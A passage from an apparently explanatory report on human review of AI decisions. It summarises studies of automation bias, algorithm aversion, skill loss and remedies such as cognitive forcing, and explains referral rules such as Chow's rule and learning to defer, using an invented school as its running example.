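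The table assumes that the hit rate stays the same as the software improves, which is optimistic because the errors that remain may be harder to see. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues tested this with face recognition in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026). Face recognition software declares two photographs a match if their similarity exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches, but the people in them look more alike. The researchers took false matches from four commercial systems at three levels of strictness and showed them to 801 untrained volunteers. Each volunteer judged nine pairs showing different people and three showing the same person, without knowing what the software had decided.

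Volunteers failed to reject 8.5 percent of the false matches at the most lenient level and 21 percent at the strictest, and d′ fell from 1.81 to 1.24. At the strictest level, d′ also differed between systems. It was 1.44 for one system's false matches and 1.06 for another's, although the systems were about equally accurate. An organisation that relies on human review should therefore check whether people can spot a system's errors, as well as how many it makes.

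Edakoth and colleagues rightly conclude that human review can substantially reduce false matches. Their volunteers rejected 79 percent of the false matches, but also 33 percent of the true ones. At those rates, review would reduce the total number of errors only if more than about 30 percent of the matches reaching the reviewer were false. The volunteers would probably do better at work, because the researchers chose the true matches that the software found least alike, and a test in which three quarters of the pairs show different people may encourage people to answer "different". Police might also accept wrongly rejecting many true matches to avoid arresting one wrong person, though border staff with a queue to clear might not.

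Physicians had a similar difficulty in an experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. When the system was right 90 percent of the time, they were right 81 percent of the time, so patients would have done better with the system alone. When the researchers lowered the system's accuracy to 60 percent and then further, participants were more accurate than the system but less accurate than people working without it.

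Schlicker and colleagues offer two standards for successful oversight. The first is that it produces better results than the AI alone, and the second is only that its results are no worse than an unaided human's. While the system worked well, the participants met the second standard at best, and once it had begun to fail, they met only the first. A hospital should decide which standard it wants before it buys the system. The first makes sense if the alternative to oversight is full automation, and the second if the alternative is to go on without AI.

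The pattern holds well beyond medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. In one pair of experiments, the AI was 73 percent accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were 55 percent accurate and the combination was 69 percent accurate, below the AI alone. On the birds, people alone were 81 percent accurate and the combination was 90 percent accurate, above both people and the AI alone.

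Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. That would explain why reviewers help least where the AI is strongest. The experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so the cases where reviewers help least are probably more common now.

These averages don't prove that review of a strong system must fail. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice and participants got this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, they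 clearly did worse. No experiment had varied the feedback itself, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

People plausibly need feedback to learn when a system is unreliable, but the invented school would struggle to provide it. Its teachers would wait months to see how a pupil did. Even then, if a flagged pupil passed every exam, the flag might have been wrong or the extra help might have worked. The school could learn faster by having teachers review old files whose outcomes it already knows. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planting known faults and recording how many the reviewer catches, a related check listed in its 2026 table of conditions for competent review.

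### What the human's answer can change

A reviewer's hit rate matters only if the system lets them act on what they find. Chiodo and colleagues describe three kinds of human involvement, ranging from accepting a route to discussing the whole journey. They define each kind using an oracle machine, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that can stop, ask an outside source (the oracle, in this case a human) a question and continue with the answer.

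The relevant measure is the number of *real queries* the program makes. A query is real if different answers can lead to different final outputs, not counting answers that merely stop the program.

- In *trivial monitoring*, there are no real queries. The program computes what mathematicians call a total function, so its input fixes its output, and the human can only let it finish or stop it.
- In *endpoint action*, there is exactly one real query, and the human's answer is the final output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program converts one problem into a single question about another and adopts the answer.
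- In *involved interaction*, there is more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program can keep asking and use each answer to decide what to do next.

At the school, a teacher who can only withhold a label is trivially monitoring the software. That teacher can keep a wrong flag out of a pupil's record but can't flag a pupil the software missed, so the 60 percent hit rate in the earlier calculations would be much less useful. A teacher who reads the software's recommendation and then enters the label is performing an endpoint action. The interaction is involved if the software prompts the teacher to explain a pupil's absence, revises its assessment, and then prompts the teacher about something the answer raised.

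A fixed list of questions adds less than it seems to, because in theory a program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to one that asks a single question with 2²⁰ possible answers. In practice, no teacher could choose from more than a million options, and Chiodo and colleagues accept that their mathematics leaves out such human limits. It also leaves out the quality of the answers, which will be poor if the teacher can't tell a struggling pupil from a quiet one, however often the software asks.

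It can be hard to tell from outside which arrangement an organisation has. A program might record a teacher's opinion but not use it. The school could test for this by entering different opinions for the same pupil and checking whether the label ever changes.

#### Explanation and responsibility

In trivial monitoring, the software produces the label and the teacher lets it stand. The teacher may be unable to explain the label, because that requires explaining the software. It is fair to hold the teacher responsible for failing to stop an obvious mistake, but not for a flaw that nothing on the screen revealed.

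An endpoint action also leaves a clear record because one person made the last decision, so it is tempting to blame that person for everything that went wrong earlier. Chiodo and colleagues describe the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris, where the alarm system left the final step to people, though it did not use AI. The alarm message did not give the fire's exact location. The employee who received it was working alone on his third day in the job. The guard he sent to look climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alarm and the call to the fire brigade. The employee could have called sooner, but other people had designed the message, the training and the rule that someone must check before calling.

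Chiodo and colleagues think the law should encourage involved interaction, even though it makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused the result. Each of the person's answers changes the software's next question, and each question changes how the person sees the case. The researchers call this trade-off between influence and explanation unavoidable, even if the organisation keeps a full log.

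A log of the teacher's answers can settle some disputes about responsibility, but not all of them. An engineer could change one answer, rerun the software and see whether the label changed. But the software might then ask a question the teacher was never asked, and nobody can be sure how the teacher would have answered.

For the remaining cases, Chiodo and colleagues look to British law on asbestos. Workers who had breathed asbestos fibres at several firms developed a fatal cancer, and doctors could not establish whose fibres had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer that had materially increased the risk liable in proportion to the worker's exposure there, so an employer responsible for 30 percent of the exposure paid 30 percent of the damages. Courts might similarly divide liability among the developer, the organisation and the reviewer instead of leaving it all with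 the reviewer. This would be difficult because, although a court can count the years someone worked at a factory, there is no obvious way to calculate what share of a wrong label came from the teacher's third answer.

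## Following the machine too much and overriding it too much

A teacher may approve a wrong label from the software because they never opened the pupil's file, or because they saw that the file contradicted the label but trusted the software anyway. The first teacher needed a reason to look, while the second needed the confidence to act on what the file showed. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of changing correct outputs, and a measure that prevents one mistake can encourage the other.

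### Ways of following too much

It helps to separate automation bias from complacency and anchoring, though people often use "automation bias" for any excessive trust in a machine. In *automation bias*, the reviewer has evidence that the output is wrong but gives the output more weight than the evidence. For example, a teacher sees that a pupil has failed three tests but approves the label "not at risk" anyway. In *complacency*, the reviewer doesn't look for evidence, usually because the system has been right so often. In *anchoring*, the reviewer forms a judgement, but it shifts toward a number they have seen. A teacher who would have put a pupil's risk of failing at 60 percent says 40 percent after seeing the software's estimate of 20 percent.

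Nobody can tell from the approved label alone which of these happened. Experimenters can find out by recording which files people open, or by asking for a judgement both with and without the machine's advice.

The worry is much older than modern AI. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate work because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the tasks they could not automate, such as watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades when the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in operator training.

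Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested part of this in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Participants who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored the instruments less well than those without it. The aided participants made *omission errors*, missing events that the aid had not announced, and *commission errors*, following wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other instruments that were always right. Teachers at the invented school risk an omission error whenever the software fails to flag a pupil who needs help.

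### Experts who receive wrong advice

Time pressure could plausibly make reviewers follow a machine too readily. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then to judge the same images two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The estimates came from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

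The AI reduced the average error in the experts' estimates from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 under the countdown. But one method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25 percent tumour cells, so it matters whether an estimate is above or below that threshold. In the 560 estimates they made with the AI, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI 67 times, and were right 29 times and wrong 38 times.

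Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 harmful reversals by all 560 estimates and report an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. This understates how readily the experts gave in to wrong advice, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But some of the reversals might have happened anyway, since people's estimates vary when they repeat a task two weeks later, and no comparison group repeated it without AI.

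There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. Those with the countdown were more serious, with estimates off by an average of 27.8 points instead of 19.4. These averages rest on very few cases, but the experts' general reliance on the AI also rose with the countdown.

A standard measure of such reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

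A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, on a scale from zero (ignoring it) to one (adopting it). Moving halfway is sensible if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, so a shift toward the machine is not in itself an error. In this case, however, the shift moved a correct estimate across the 25 percent line.

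Rosbach and colleagues fitted a model in which the final estimate is a weighted combination of the expert's own estimate and the AI's. With the countdown, the expert's weight fell from 0.57 to 0.50 and the AI's rose from 0.41 to 0.48. The experts gave poor advice less weight than good advice, but still moved their estimates toward it.

More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which experience also offered some protection against wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and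 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

These gaps compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another study, in which wrong AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate on simulated diagnoses than they were without AI advice.

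Learning about AI's weaknesses doesn't seem to be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the group without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three cases, the gap on the cases with planted errors was about twice the overall gap. Using the AI was optional, but about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Because every participant had taken the course,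 the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

It is not clear how much of this is specific to machines. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants less accurate whichever label it carried. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a readiness to follow any advice, in which case a school that replaced its software with an outside consultant would have a similar problem.

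Some studies find no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while five of the nine used paid online workers who had little reason to check carefully. The pathology and mammogram results show that experts can have the bias too, but no patient's treatment depended on those answers. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and the notes of doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, although a chatbot could still mislead a few doctors without leaving a detectable pattern.

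### Refusing good advice

Under-reliance means discounting advice that would have improved the decision. One well-known form is algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In their experiments, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had seen it do better than a human.

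Under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because when a doctor ignores correct advice, the result looks like an ordinary human error. If the doctor instead follows wrong advice and a patient is harmed, there is a record of the machine's mistake, and people can ask why nobody caught it.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors in the same people. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

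When physicians were wrong and the assistant was right, they adopted its answer 64 percent of the time, so they rejected more than a third of the advice that would have helped them. When they were right and the assistant was wrong, they kept their own answer 65 percent of the time. Both rates depended heavily on the citations.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support the AI's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
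|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77 percent) | 17 of 50 (34 percent) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (35 percent) | 23 of 25 (92 percent) |

The physicians had good reason to rely on the citations, because the assistant was right far more often when a source supported its answer. But relying on them also made the physicians vulnerable to wrong answers that a source seemed to support. Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some physicians may have judged a source supportive because they already found the answer persuasive.

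Two years earlier, doctors had gained almost nothing from a model that outperformed them. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians GPT-4 along with their usual resources and others the usual resources alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, of the 50 physicians, those with the model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Stubbornness probably explains some of that gap, but the physicians had to write their own questions to the model and may not have obtained its best answers, so the whole gap shouldn't be blamed on their refusing its advice.

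The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending and found that people ignored an AI and were swayed by it at the same time. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had done.

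Some professionals decided alone. Others had a "fair" AI that took no account of gender or nationality, or a "generic" one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told them which AI they had. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned considerably more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than those who decided alone.

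Yet they were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI replaced it with a preference for men. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, so reviewers can pass on a system's bias even when they resist most of its advice.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The label fits how rarely people followed the AI, but it implies that overriding was a mistake. Someone who rejected the generic AI's choice of a man because it was discriminatory might have lost money and still acted well. But the professionals did not reject the generic AI any more often. In follow-up interviews, they tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for better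 guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends such guidance and giving people data on their own performance and possible biases.

People can also be right to override the machine. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there used a risk score, which software calculated from public records, to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and found that workers had been less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

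The workers had heard what the caller said and could look at the family's records themselves, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score. That may be why they did better than the probation officers whose overrides made risk predictions less accurate. The study shows that the workers resisted miscalculated scores, but it doesn't show that they made the right decision about each child, because even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a family.

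### The balance across many experiments

In a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people working with AI did better than people alone by an average of 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a teacher does when assigning a label. Tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

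Newer evidence looks much like the old. There had been some reason to expect improvement, because *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the loss was no longer detectable in the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone built a self-updating meta-analysis in which AI agents find papers and extract the results. Its October 2026 run covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The margins of error for the old and new losses overlap, so this doesn't show that the loss has grown. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, and the experiments that tested the AI alone may not be typical.

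These averages help show whether people follow the AI too much or override it too much. If the AI alone is better than the person and the person always adopts its answer, the combination does exactly as well as the AI. It can do worse only if the person overrides the AI and is wrong more often than right when doing so. So when people see a strong system's answer before choosing and still do worse than the system, they are overriding it too much, as the break-even rule would predict. With a chatbot, the person may instead have never got the good answer out of it.

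The experiments with planted errors seem to show the opposite, but 30 to 50 percent of the advice in them was wrong, compared with 2 percent of the labels at the invented school. The school's teachers may well trust the 200 wrong labels too much and the 9,800 correct ones too little. A campaign against automation bias could lead them to accept fewer of the wrong labels but override more of the correct ones, leaving more pupils with the wrong label overall.

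### Loss of skill

Working with a machine may also change what a reviewer can do without it. Bainbridge made this point long ago, and a 2025 study of colonoscopy seemed to confirm it. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

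A six-point drop matters because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop cancer later. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to mark adenomas, and so searched less actively when it was off.

But the study was observational. The patients before and after were different people, and the centres performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is still below the original 28.4 percent. Unless the software was useless, something other than lost skill probably lowered the figures, such as a change in the patients or the workload. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to work with AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare both groups with the software off.

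Three months also seems a short time for someone who has performed thousands of examinations to lose a skill. A habit of attention may be easier to lose and to recover. The longer-term danger is to people who never acquire the skill. A new teacher who has always seen the software's label first may never learn to recognise a struggling pupil, and so could not catch the software's mistakes.

The usual remedy is regular practice without the machine. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. The school could withhold the labels for one class in ten and ask its teachers to make their own, which would also show how accurate the teachers are unaided. But some pupils would get a less accurate label for the sake of their teachers' practice.

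### Judging before seeing the output

If a reviewer commits to an answer before seeing the machine's, the machine's answer can't anchor it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this measure and two similar ones, which made people wait for the AI's advice or ask for it. Taken together, these "cognitive forcing" measures reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. If an office requires a first answer, staff may type a random one to get to the advice.

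The approach has since failed a direct test in medicine. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians diagnose written cases with a system based on GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other gave its own answers first. For both groups, the system then summarized where clinician and AI agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the AI first scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The overall difference between the two groups could easily be chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who answered first scored 8.9 points lower, a statistically significant difference.

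Part of the reason may be that the AI was also anchored, in its case on the clinicians' answers. The clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system before it gave its opinion. In a sample of those cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses reappeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 percent of the time. When the AI went first, all three matched only 3 percent of the time. A better design would hide the clinician's answer from the AI until both have given their diagnoses.

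Judging before seeing the AI's advice has another weakness that no design can remove. It protects the reviewer's independent judgement, which is useful only if that judgement is good. If the AI is right more often than the reviewer, a reviewer who has already settled firmly on an answer may reject good advice because of it.

### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI's output more convincing without helping reviewers see when it rests on bad reasons. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures showing what the AI had relied on did not remove the effect. In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. *AutoAnalysis* finds a larger gain over unaided people when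 the AI provides explanations. However, this is an association across different experiments, and the average gain could be larger even if more people also accepted wrong answers, as the dermatologists did.

How easily the reviewer can check an explanation seems to matter. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when verifying the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch. For example, a teacher can check "absent for 15 of the last 20 days" against the register, but checking "low engagement score" would take as much work as assessing the pupil.

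Even when an AI suggestion is easy to check, accepting it can take less effort than correcting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants labelling data with AI suggestions corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. The school should therefore ask for a written reason with every decision or with none, rather than only with overrides.

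### Warnings and planted errors

A warning on doubtful cases can direct attention where it is needed. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested this with 72 physicians who had training in AI. As in the earlier trial in Pakistan, three of six ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

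This is one of the better results for any remedy, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial can't show which one helped. The light also depends on other AI models detecting the error. If they make the same mistake, a green light will presumably make a wrong answer harder to reject, much as a supportive citation did.

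Planted errors can be used for training as well as for experiments. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with a computer aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely. The training reduced complacency, but whether it would help someone who looks at the contrary evidence and trusts the machine anyway is less clear.

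Practising on files in which every third label is wrong could also make teachers object too much, because they will learn to expect errors. Dietvorst's experiments suggest that watching a system fail can also make people unwilling to use it at all. The school should therefore tell teachers that real errors are much rarer, and mix in surprising but correct labels, as Peh and colleagues recommend for tests.

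### Changing the work instead of the reviewer

All these remedies leave the reviewer with a finished answer to accept or reject. Conversation may work better. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in dialogue with one of two AI models. People alone were right 55.5 percent of the time. Dialogue with the stronger model raised their accuracy by 24 percentage points, and dialogue with the weaker one, which was right only 39 percent of the time by itself, raised it by 16. People also improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, so they can't merely have copied its answers.

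Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received fixed advice with an explanation and could not reply. In that experiment, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. The contrast supports letting reviewers question the system. But the two datasets involved different people, questions and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only cause of the difference. A fluent system can also persuade someone to abandon a right answer, and between 9 and 12 percent of the answers in the dialogues changed from right to wrong.

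The task could also be divided so that nobody reviews a complete answer. *AutoAnalysis* finds better results where people and AI handled different parts of the work. At the school, the software might summarise attendance and marks while the teacher reports on what happens in class, and a fixed rule would combine the two. The teacher would have no label to follow or override. However, the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways too. Someone would also still have to decide what to do when the rule gave an absurd result.

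## Uncertainty: when a case should go to a human

The school could let its software settle the clear cases and have teachers check its labels only in the doubtful ones. Review is more likely to reduce errors this way, because a larger share of the labels that teachers see will be wrong. But the software has to pick out the doubtful cases, and a case can be doubtful for several reasons.

### Four things a decision-maker may not know

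| What nobody knows | At the school | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| How a noisy case will turn out | Two pupils have identical records, and one will fail | More facts about these two pupils, if anyone has them |
| Whether the system has seen such cases | A pupil arrives from a country whose schools the software has no data on | Records of similar pupils |
| Whether the system's confidence is calibrated | The software attaches 95 percent confidence to labels that may be right less often | The outcomes of past labels |
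| Which outcome is right by the values at stake | A pupil will pass every exam but is miserable, and staff disagree about whether that counts as "at risk" | A decision by people with the authority to make it |

Research on systems that can decline to answer focuses on noise and unfamiliarity. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call refusals for these two reasons ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as refusing a case in a region where the right label is unclear, and novelty rejection as refusing one in a region with little or no training data.

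A noisy case should go to a teacher only if the teacher knows something the software doesn't, because a teacher who sees the same marks and attendance figures can only guess too.

Textbooks usually divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* uncertainty, which no amount of data removes, and *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this division is incomplete. Suppose that all of a system's training data come from one group, in which outcomes are as random as coin tosses. Everyone in a second group has the same outcome, but the system has no data showing which one. A single record from the second group would reveal that outcome, but even a million more records from the first group would not.

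Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data can reduce from ignorance that only data from elsewhere can reduce. Real groups are less uniform than this, so the school would need records from more than one newly arrived pupil. But if only one record in 10,000 comes from such a pupil, collecting a few thousand more records in the usual way will probably add no newly arrived pupils.

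Unfamiliar cases can also be hard to detect. A common method is to train several copies of a model and treat disagreement between them as a sign that a case is unfamiliar. Young shows that training can make all the copies give the same answer on a case even when they have no useful data about it. Under other conditions, their disagreement reflects only the random settings they started from. The school shouldn't rely on agreement between copies, and could also refer every pupil with less than a year of records to a human.

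Even what counts as pure chance depends partly on the system. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, points out that a simple model may keep making errors that a better-suited model would avoid, however much data the simple model receives. Researchers disagree about whether such errors are irreducible. For the school, it matters more whether someone can resolve the doubt before the label takes effect, and what that would require.

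Data can show how many unhappy pupils later leave school, but someone still has to decide whether unhappiness by itself should count as being "at risk". The software may predict with high confidence that a pupil will pass, but that doesn't settle whether an unhappy pupil who passes is at risk. Such cases need a rule that sends them to a human because of their type, however confident the software is.

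### Chow's rule

For the other cases, the school can compare the loss it would risk by letting the label stand with the loss from asking a teacher. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) recommends this general approach of basing the measure of uncertainty on the decision and the losses it may cause.

The classic version comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The machine finds the most probable label and keeps it if its probability is high enough. Otherwise it rejects the case. The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. If *q* is the probability that the label is right, *L* the cost of a wrong label and *r* the cost of a referral, letting the label stand costs (1 − q) × L on average. Referral is therefore cheaper when

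q < 1 − r/L.

Suppose the school assigns a penalty of 100 to a wrong label and 5 to a review. If teachers never made mistakes, the software should refer every label with a confidence below 95 percent. If they get 8 percent of the referred cases wrong, a referral carries an average penalty of 13 (5 for the review plus 8 for the teachers' errors), and the threshold falls to 87 percent.

The relevant error rate is the teachers' rate on referred cases, which may be much higher than their usual rate because these cases are harder.

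| Teachers' error rate on referred cases | Average cost of a referral | Refer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 5 | 95 percent |
| 8 percent | 13 | 87 percent |
| 20 percent | 25 | 75 percent |

Suppose the school's software is 99 percent confident in 9,500 labels and 79 percent confident in the other 500, and both figures are accurate. The first group then contains 95 of the 200 errors and the second contains 105. If teachers review the 500 labels and get 8 percent of them wrong, 40 errors remain in that group and the total falls from 200 to 135. At three minutes a label, this review takes 25 hours, compared with 500 hours to check every label.

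If the teachers get 20 percent of the 500 cases wrong, they leave 100 errors instead of 105. Avoiding five errors isn't worth 500 reviews at a cost of 5 each, so the software should decide these cases. A school that assumed its teachers made no mistakes, and therefore set its threshold at 95 percent, would still refer these cases to them.

The calculation treats a missed pupil and an unneeded flag as equally bad. If they aren't, the school needs two thresholds. Suppose a missed pupil counts as 100 units of harm, an unneeded flag as 10 and a review as 5, and the teachers who review cases make no mistakes. The software should then leave a pupil unflagged if the estimated risk is below 5 percent, flag the pupil if it is above 50 percent, and refer everyone in between to a teacher.

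### Comparing the machine with a particular person

Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, as though all teachers were equally good at all cases. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the expected error of whoever will make the decision, a method they called "learning to defer".

Their example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is very inaccurate on a form that lacks pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising that form, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. If the doctor knows an illness well, the model should refer even cases it is fairly confident about. Madras and colleagues apply the same reasoning to fairness. If a doctor's decisions are biased against a group and the model's are less so, the model should refer fewer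 patients from that group.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, state the rule for a single case. When all errors are equally bad and asking is free, the system should refer if the person is at least as likely to be right as the machine, given what the machine can observe about the case. With the school's costs, this becomes

refer if q < h − 0.05,

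where *h* is the teacher's probability of being right about this pupil. The 0.05 is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a wrong label. Suppose the software is 85 percent confident about each of two pupils. One has a teacher who has taught them for two years and would be right 97 percent of the time, so the threshold is 92 percent and the software should refer. The other has a new teacher who would be right 82 percent of the time, so the threshold is 77 percent and the label should stand.

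Mozannar and Sontag show that training the software first and then comparing it with an estimate of how good the teachers are can waste a simple model's limited capacity. In their example, an expert classifies one group perfectly, but the model can't fit both groups well. If the model learns by itself, it compromises between the groups and does badly on both, whereas learning together with the rule for referral lets it concentrate on the group that the expert doesn't already handle. Their method trains the two together by adding "refer" to the labels the model can choose, and it learns from samples of the expert's past decisions.

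*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes later work that extends the method to several experts. The school might choose between a class teacher, a special-needs coordinator and a psychologist.

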